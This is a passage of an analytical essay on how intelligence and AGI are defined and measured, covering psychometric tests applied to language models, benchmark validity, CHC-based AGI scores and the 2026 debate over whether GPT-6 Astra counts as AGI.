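Choosing the weights means deciding which abilities matter. According to Aguilera Briones, some critics think that people who argue about AGI really disagree about which abilities and futures are worth building towards, and that a single definition is therefore neither available nor desirable.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Companies have reasons to use such terms loosely, since a firm that announces "AGI" without specifying a test may attract investors, and nobody can prove it wrong.

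A word with a commercial origin can later acquire an exact meaning. James Watt promoted horsepower in the eighteenth century to sell steam engines to customers who used horses, and it became a precise unit of power. Aguilera Briones holds that an author's financial interest does not make a definition false but is a reason to let someone else certify the result. The marketing critique is therefore a strong objection to undefined claims, but a much weaker one to a published test that outsiders can run.

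### Several definitions with stated purposes

"Intelligence" and "AGI" are still meaningful terms despite all this disagreement. "Fluent in French" has no sharp boundary either, but a Parisian newsreader is clearly fluent and a tourist who can only order coffee is clearly not. An airline hiring cabin crew can set an exam with a somewhat arbitrary pass mark, and the exam will still separate most of the people who can do the job from those who can't.

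This reply deals with vagueness, but "intelligence" is also ambiguous. Chollet's formula gives a fast learner a much higher score than a slow one that ends up equally skilled, while a buyer who only wants puzzles solved would rate them as equal. A sharper boundary would not settle which rating is right, because one measures learning speed and the other measures final skill.

Carnap, whose method Chen uses to look for a single definition of intelligence, found the same problem with "probability". Some people meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought that no broader concept could cover both, so he explicated them separately and ended up with two definitions.

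The same approach would give intelligence several definitions, each with a stated purpose. Aguilera Briones points out that a fault may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. People who only need a shared vocabulary can live with vagueness, while forecasters need something that follows a measurable trend. A safety rule should take effect early, even if that means some false alarms. A contract that ends a company's rights once a system reaches AGI must avoid false alarms, and it needs a test whose result independent assessors will accept.

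There is still a good case for a common definition within each purpose. Two laboratories that want to know whose system learns faster have to measure learning in the same way. But computer scientists already manage with more than one meaning of "complexity". Chen notes that they use it both for the time or memory an algorithm needs and for the number of layers in a neural network.

The danger is that people will leave out the purpose when they report a result. A company could meet the easiest definition of AGI and announce only that it had built AGI. Stating the definition before the test and repeating it with the result would make this harder. It would also limit the conclusions anyone could draw from comparing people and machines. A machine might do more kinds of paid work than a person but need far more practice to learn a new one, and those two results would not establish which was more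 intelligent.

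## Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Even with an agreed definition of intelligence, a person's and a machine's scores on the same test are comparable only if the test measures the same attribute in both. Suppose a teacher asks a child for 7 × 8. The child hasn't memorised the answer but knows that 7 × 4 is 28, and doubles it to get 56. A calculator with a built-in multiplication table looks up the answer. Both are correct, but the question tested reasoning in the child and only retrieval in the calculator.

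The condition that fails here is called measurement invariance: a test must measure the same attribute in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score, ξ (xi) is the attribute, y is some level of it, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If children who can't reason about numbers get 7 × 8 right 5 per cent of the time by guessing, the calculator, which can't reason either, should also get it right 5 per cent of the time, but it is always right.

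Psychologists check for invariance by estimating, separately for each group, how strongly each question depends on the attribute. This is the question's loading, as in the one-factor model of g. If the loadings differ, the scores don't mean the same thing in both groups. This can also happen between groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers taking the same test in English. Sühr and colleagues say that giving an AI system a human test is like strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

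### Questionnaires written for people

Many of the direct checks on language models have used personality and attitude questionnaires. An item in one questionnaire asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which means that open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variance in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and open-mindedness explained only about 6 per cent of the variance. GPT-4 is an old model, and 100 runs of one model may not count as a population, but studies of more models have also found problems.

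Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave personality and risk tests to 56 models for *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). They found that 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the question was. The figure for people was 9 to 16 per cent. Earlier studies, summarised in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), found that models often agree with both a statement and its opposite.

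Scores also depend on the language of the questionnaire. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared scores in English with those in seven other languages and found differences of 5 to 20.2 per cent in 43 of 112 categories. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes the correlation was negative. A company that used such a test to pick the least sexist model might do worse than by picking at random.

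These failures matter less for tests of ability. A model that agrees with everything will get a misleading personality score, but agreeing doesn't help it multiply 7 by 8. A preference for option A could still distort its score on a multiple-choice exam. The larger problem with ability tests is that a machine may reach the right answers by a different method than people use, as the calculator does.

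### A general factor in language models

One way to test this is to check whether machines' scores have the same structure as people's. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and cut the sample to 591 because many were near-copies of one another. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

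All the correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. The correlations were higher than in people partly because half of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and none tested spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test.

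The rest of the CHC structure carried over less well. Ilić and Gignac's model with four broad abilities below the general factor gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with the general factor and one combined factor for reading and knowledge fitted acceptably. This is only weak evidence that machines' abilities are organised differently from people's, because the tests were imperfect stand-ins for the human ones. Two of the three tests of fluid reasoning were school mathematics. Reading and subject knowledge are also hard to separate in people, and correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren.

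Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". They took seriously Gignac and Szodorai's argument that language models show achievement rather than intelligence, because training prepares them for the kinds of questions the tests contain. Pupils at a good school may likewise do better in history, chemistry and French than pupils at a bad one because they are better taught. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac concluded that the factor reflects achievement, but they left the question open.

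### How the factor could arise without a shared ability

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose older models score either 20 or 30 on each of two tests, and newer models score either 70 or 80. If every combination is equally common, the two scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but their correlation is 0.96 when the generations are combined.

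Training data can have a similar effect. Developers train on much of the same public text, and one that uses more of it will probably improve its model at both history and chemistry, even if the model has no ability that serves both. Developers also know which benchmarks customers look at, and a company that works hard on all of them will raise all its scores. These explanations resemble Thomson's account of g, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small elements.

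Krakauer tested how much of the common factor in AI benchmark scores is due to progress over time, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis covers 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks. The first component, the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and for 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the upward trend in each benchmark. Progress over time therefore inflates the factor but doesn't create most of it. The correction doesn't account for shared training data or for developers who optimise for known tests.

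Model size is another possible explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 tasks from a set of reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for each model's number of parameters. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. When the analysis included size and allowed for its non-linear effect, two large factors replaced this one, explaining 41 and 36 per cent.

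Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because size explained slightly less than half of the variation in the factor. If larger networks have more general ability because of their size, subtracting the effect of size may also remove some of the ability being measured. Similarly, adjusting weightlifters' results for muscle mass would remove much of the strength that the competition is meant to measure.

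Sühr and colleagues raise the same problem about training compute. Suppose a developer shows that models which do well on older intelligence benchmarks also do well on a new one. All the benchmarks might be measuring how much computation went into training. The older benchmarks can't validate the new one unless somebody has validated them first, so the reasoning is circular in the same way as Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure.

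### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also looked at separate periods and describes a "rise and fall of G" on four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived in September 2024.

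The 92 per cent figure comes from eight models and the 64 per cent figure from four, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to destroy any real link between benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in twenty. Chance would produce that figure more often with four models, so it is weak evidence of a real link.

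A smaller fall appears on five benchmarks, from 92 per cent in the period that ended in March 2024 to 77 per cent in the following six months. This fall is better supported, but each period still included only seven models. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. If every new model scores between 90 and 95, much of the difference between them is noise, and the correlations will fall even if ability is as general as before. Employers have the same problem when they study only the high scorers they hired.

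Krakauer thinks specialisation is growing beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. If you subtract a pupil's average from each of five marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so any mark above the average must be offset by others below it. With five tests that count and vary equally, this effect alone makes the remaining correlations average −0.25.

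Individual pairs of tests may be more informative. Scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still correlated after the subtraction, as were scores in school arithmetic and programming. Both pairings are plausible, but a sample of 19 models is weak evidence of how machine abilities are grouped.

### An AGI score based on CHC theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a model of human abilities directly to machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it by measuring ten abilities adapted from CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the paper, helped to build that theory by combining Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system has to score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

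| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts with their own points. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for working out a rule from examples, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. Retrieving memories has 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none for not making things up.

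Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. Graders assess each system themselves, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the exact questions, but two graders could reasonably give the same model different total scores.

The published scores are now a poor guide to the best models' abilities, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used them in November 2026. GPT-5 lost points on working out rules from examples and on adapting to feedback. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, which requires both, suggests it would score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so later models can't score higher there. The standard is a well-educated adult, so a model that proves a famous conjecture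 gets the same mathematics score as one that is only good at calculus.

### The weights

CHC theory doesn't specify how much each ability should count. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning were worth 20 per cent each, and the other six abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 79 per cent. If the three kinds of memory were worth 20 per cent each instead, it would score 44 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but bases half of its generality score on sensing and moving, so a chatbot that scored nothing for those could not get more than 50 per cent.

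Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights affects any claim about how far there is left to go. A headline that AI is "57 per cent of the way to AGI" would depend heavily on the decision to count ten abilities equally. The choice doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because 100 per cent requires full marks for everything. It also doesn't affect the order of GPT-4 and GPT-5, since GPT-5 did at least as well on every ability.

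*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a further objection, that averaging the scores can make a system look broadly capable when it lacks something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about their own score, noting that a system with 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the scores instead would be too harsh, because GPT-5's single zero would give it a total of zero, the same as a system that could do nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each ability, which avoids both problems.

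### Human abilities as the standard

CHC theory is based on how people differ, so it could miss an ability that everyone has to much the same degree. For example, school marks would not show that pupils can recognise their own mothers. A test built on CHC theory might therefore not reveal that a machine lacked such an ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. Including speed fits awkwardly with that aim, since the same model would score higher on faster chips. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues do not count speed among their ten faculties. They also object that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. A score of 100 per cent on that test represents someone who has mastered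 everything on its list, which many people with degrees have not.

A list of human abilities is still a sensible way to decide whether AI has reached human level, but it would be a bad way to find out what abilities machines have, because it leaves out anything that people can't do.

### Tools, checklists and predictions

Even with an agreed list, the test conditions can change what a test measures. A language model that can't store new memories may keep a long transcript of earlier conversations and reread it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and say it is inefficient and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated information. Krakauer argues that testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. An employer who wants an assistant to remember clients should allow the transcript, but a psychologist measuring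 memory would exclude it, just as they would take away a person's notebook.

Aguilera Briones's more basic objection is that the research behind CHC theory was done on people, so it can't show that adapted questions measure the same property in machines, or that a score means the same thing for two machines with different designs.

One reply is to treat the score as a checklist. An examiner can pass a self-driving car on parking without knowing whether it estimates distance as people do. On this reading, GPT-5's 57 per cent is a weighted count of the tasks it could do, so measurement invariance doesn't matter.

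This reply works, but a checklist supports fewer conclusions than a psychological test. Psychologists use a short test to predict how someone will do at tasks it doesn't include, and they have decades of evidence about which abilities go together in people. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because hardly anyone who knows the law would do so. Language models have taken bar exams too, and Sühr and colleagues warn that the publicity encourages misplaced trust. They point to three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

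### How well benchmarks show what they measure

Tests that engineers write for AI avoid some of these problems, but they need evidence of validity too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested.
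- 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 32.4 per cent compared the results with a human baseline.
- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two people reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers also date from 2024 or earlier. But so few of them include any statistics that moderate disagreement between reviewers would hardly change the conclusion. Without an estimate of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 84 is better than one that scores 82 or whether the difference is due to chance.

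The review also found that 27.0 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever questions were easily available, such as those in old exam papers. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A person who solves the problems can usually manage bigger numbers given a calculator or more time. Language models struggled with bigger numbers when Bean and colleagues wrote, so this ordinary ability test would have overrated them, a failure of measurement invariance.

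Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, so a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting separately and allowing retries.

The mix of questions also matters. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that a simple average over all questions rewards a model for extra training in law, though nobody thinks this raises general intelligence.

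### Tests made for machines

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They accept that comparing people and models on the same questions can be informative, but they object to treating the results as measurements of a human trait. Gignac and Szodorai similarly call for a discipline of "AI metrics", with standards for reliability and validity like those in psychology.

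Such tests would need to be calibrated on a population, as IQ tests are on people of a given age, but it isn't obvious what population to use. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many are variations on a few originals, and new ones soon replace them. Researchers also disagree about whether a model is more like one person or a crowd, since it can play many different characters. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may have no useful meaning for a model, and models may have important traits that people lack.

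Researchers can control test conditions more tightly with machines than with people. They can give a model the same question a thousand times, with the answers in a different order each time, without the model retaining its earlier attempts. They can also give several models identical extra training before a test to reduce the effect of differences in preparation, whereas they cannot equalize people's upbringing. This training would help with the problem in Chollet's formula, which requires a figure for each system's prior knowledge.

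Writing new questions for machines is not enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used an instrument designed for language models, and the models' self-reports still differed from their behavior. A test for machines has to predict what they do. Thurstone made a similar demand in 1921, when he insisted that testers say what a test is good for.

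Other researchers think that the main purpose of benchmarks is to rank models, and that they already do this. Sühr and colleagues attribute this view to Moritz Hardt. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed but their order stayed the same. That order may be all an engineer needs to choose between two models. Sühr and colleagues reply that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data, and people and machines can't be trained on the same data. A language model that scores higher than most people on one reasoning test may therefore score lower than them on another.

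## One model judged by several definitions

Whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on the definition, just as its performance relative to people can depend on the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Over two weeks that month, some people said that it was AGI, some said that it wasn't, and others said that AGI had arrived years earlier.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he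 said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and would soon have 400,000 more. He didn't say what he meant by AGI, and he had used at least two definitions before. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang and Nvidia have defined it as AI that gets top-tier scores in professional certifications and standardised tests across many fields. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved by that test, Fortune (2026) reported. If he was right, his September post either used a different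 definition or announced something that had already happened.

Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. It also says Brockman was using OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", though his published remarks don't mention it. That definition would have clarified little. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, which humans it meant and what the systems would be smarter at.

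Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and he pointed to a test of his own.

### The ten-task test

The test comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was the optimist. They chose ten tasks:

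1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
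7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they can't use ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

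Both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which is more than Huang or Brockman offered. But the pass mark is so high that failing would be weaker evidence against generality than passing would be for it. A system that did everything except write prize-winning books and screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries would score seven and fail. Hardly any human could score eight, and Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

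### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026). The paper found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Noting that no test of AGI is generally accepted, it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

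Most of the scores it used came from OpenAI. The table adds figures from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, for two other models. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous leading model, and Claude Fable 5.1 comes from its rival Anthropic.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6 | 65.7 | – |
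| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks on a computer) | 59.3 | 53.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many fields) | 57.2 | – | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of benchmarks) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra scored only 0.3 points above Sol on the combined index, and 4.5 points below Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI because of its broad performance has to explain why Fable 5.1 didn't qualify. The case for Astra is much stronger on mathematics and office workflows, and strongest on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games.

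Several of the older tests had no Astra result. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. OpenAI's launch tables omit both, along with Nilsson's employment test, the anytime intelligence test and the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra would need a robot body for the Coffee Test, but testers could run most of the others on the model as it is.

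It is reasonable to use evidence from earlier models for the imitation game, because Astra is unlikely to be worse at conversation than they were. Using evidence from a stronger model is harder to justify. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof had not yet been independently reviewed. The AGI Society concluded that it was evidence of what OpenAI could build but not of Astra's abilities. A company can have two models with different abilities without having a single model that has both.

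Astra has mathematical results of its own. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped reduce that figure to 186. OpenAI's charter uses the word "systems", so one could also argue for counting the company's models together, but Huang's claim was about Astra.

### Two scores on the same games

ARC Prize tested Astra on secret ARC-AGI-3 games and published two headline scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both scores came from the same model, run with different harnesses.

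With the standard harness, Astra keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. It is like a chess player who forgets their reasoning after each move and has only a notepad. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
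|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores are the best in each column, so they come from different levels of effort. When effort is equal, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. This may be because a model with the adapter has to work out a game's rules only once. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished nearly four times as fast.

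Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in its own shorthand for moving the coloured parts of a mechanism. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more before it understood a game.

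### Which score describes the model

The Next Web criticised the higher score under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The harness explains the gap between the two scores, but it can't explain most of the 99.9 per cent. OpenAI had found in July that a similar harness tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but tripling the 7.8 per cent on Sol's launch page gives only about 23 per cent. The harness lets a model keep its reasoning, so the benefit depends on how good that reasoning is.

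A better objection is to how OpenAI presents the scores. Its launch page lists Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI mentions only in a footnote that Astra ran with changed settings. OpenAI says these settings match real-world use better and don't specifically target the games. Even so, a comparison between models should use the same harness for all of them. That probably means comparing Astra's 62.7 with 7.8 and 30.2, which would still put Astra far ahead.

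The 99.9 figure is fairer for comparing the model with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, but it expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness as well.

A third harness, called PRO-LONG, made the comparison with people less fair again by letting Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of a model and its software.

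None of these scores accounts for cost. The cheapest run with the adapter cost $17,332, or more than $150 per game even if it covered all 110 secret games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus bonuses.

### Why a near-perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability, and it repeated the warning when discussing Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small grid, while much of what people learn, such as how to run a shop or bring up a child, has none of these.

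Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, just as being unable to swim rules someone out as a triathlete but swimming well doesn't show that they can ride a bicycle. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the games measure fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leave out much else. He doubts there will ever be a single test of AGI, because of the word "general".

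ARC Prize had stated the limit before the surprising result, so it did not change its standard in response. Its definition of AGI covers any human skill, so testers would have to sample a much broader range of tasks to support a claim that a model meets it.

### Astra under each definition

The table applies the main definitions of intelligence and AI to Astra. Under most of them, it is unclear whether Astra qualifies, usually because nobody has published the evidence needed to decide.

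| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that typically require human intelligence (the Dartmouth formula) | Yes | Success at such tasks | An account of which tasks "require" intelligence |
| Psychometric g | None | Scores from many different systems | A single system has no g |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten CHC-based abilities | Not shown | Full marks for every ability | A full set of scores, especially for storing long-term memories |
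| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | A number, with no pass mark | Expected reward in every admitted environment | Nobody can compute it |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Probably high for unfamiliar games | Skill relative to prior knowledge and experience | A measure of what Astra knew beforehand |
| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Yes within a task, doubtful between tasks | Ability that keeps growing with experience | Tests of lasting improvement after release |
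| Achieving novel goals (Gignac and Szodorai) | Yes, in games and mathematics | Objectively scored tasks that are new to the system | Details of the training data, and a wider range of tasks |
| Acting appropriately in an uncertain environment (Albus) | Yes | Success in a stated environment | A scale for how intelligent it is |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Partial | The share of jobs it can do acceptably | Trials in a sample of jobs, and a body for physical work |
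| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Comparisons with workers, weighted by value | Those comparisons |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least Emerging, perhaps much higher | Percentiles among skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | Those percentiles |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Not shown | Fast adaptation beyond human level on any human task | Tests outside games, and a definition of "useful" |
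| Predicting accurately and benefiting from it (Chen) | Probably no | Good predictions and a stake in the outcome | An agreed way to judge benefit |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Undecided | Success at eight tasks | A ruling by the judges |
| EU AI Act | An AI system, and almost certainly above the systemic-risk threshold | Inference, and training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | An official compute figure |

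The legal verdict is the clearest because the law asks for the least. If each of 100,000 chips performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training would pass the EU's threshold in about three days:

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day

The gap in the evidence is most surprising for OpenAI's charter definition. OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that compares AI with professionals on economically valuable tasks, but the launch tables don't include it. They do include AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4 per cent. Without a human baseline, that figure doesn't show whether Astra is better or worse than an office worker.

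### Facts, thresholds and meanings

Some of the disagreement about Astra is factual. Walsh said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A tester could settle that in an afternoon by giving Astra and a few eight-year-olds the same tasks. Whether Astra outperforms accountants is also a factual question, although it would take longer to answer. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He based the claim about speed on his own work, and other users could check it against theirs. Someone would have to devise a test of creativity before anyone could check the other claim.

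Other disagreements are about where to set the threshold. Two people could accept the ten-task test and agree that Astra passes five, yet disagree about whether five is enough. More testing won't settle this, because the right pass mark depends on how they plan to use the verdict. An investor might be content with a low one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said before the launch that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. Declaring it could matter a great deal if a law depended on a similar threshold. On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

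The deepest disagreements are about what intelligence means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Like *Levels of AGI*, he treats generality as separate from performance. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read and would not need vast computing power to answer simple questions. Both could accept every score in OpenAI's tables and still disagree about Astra.

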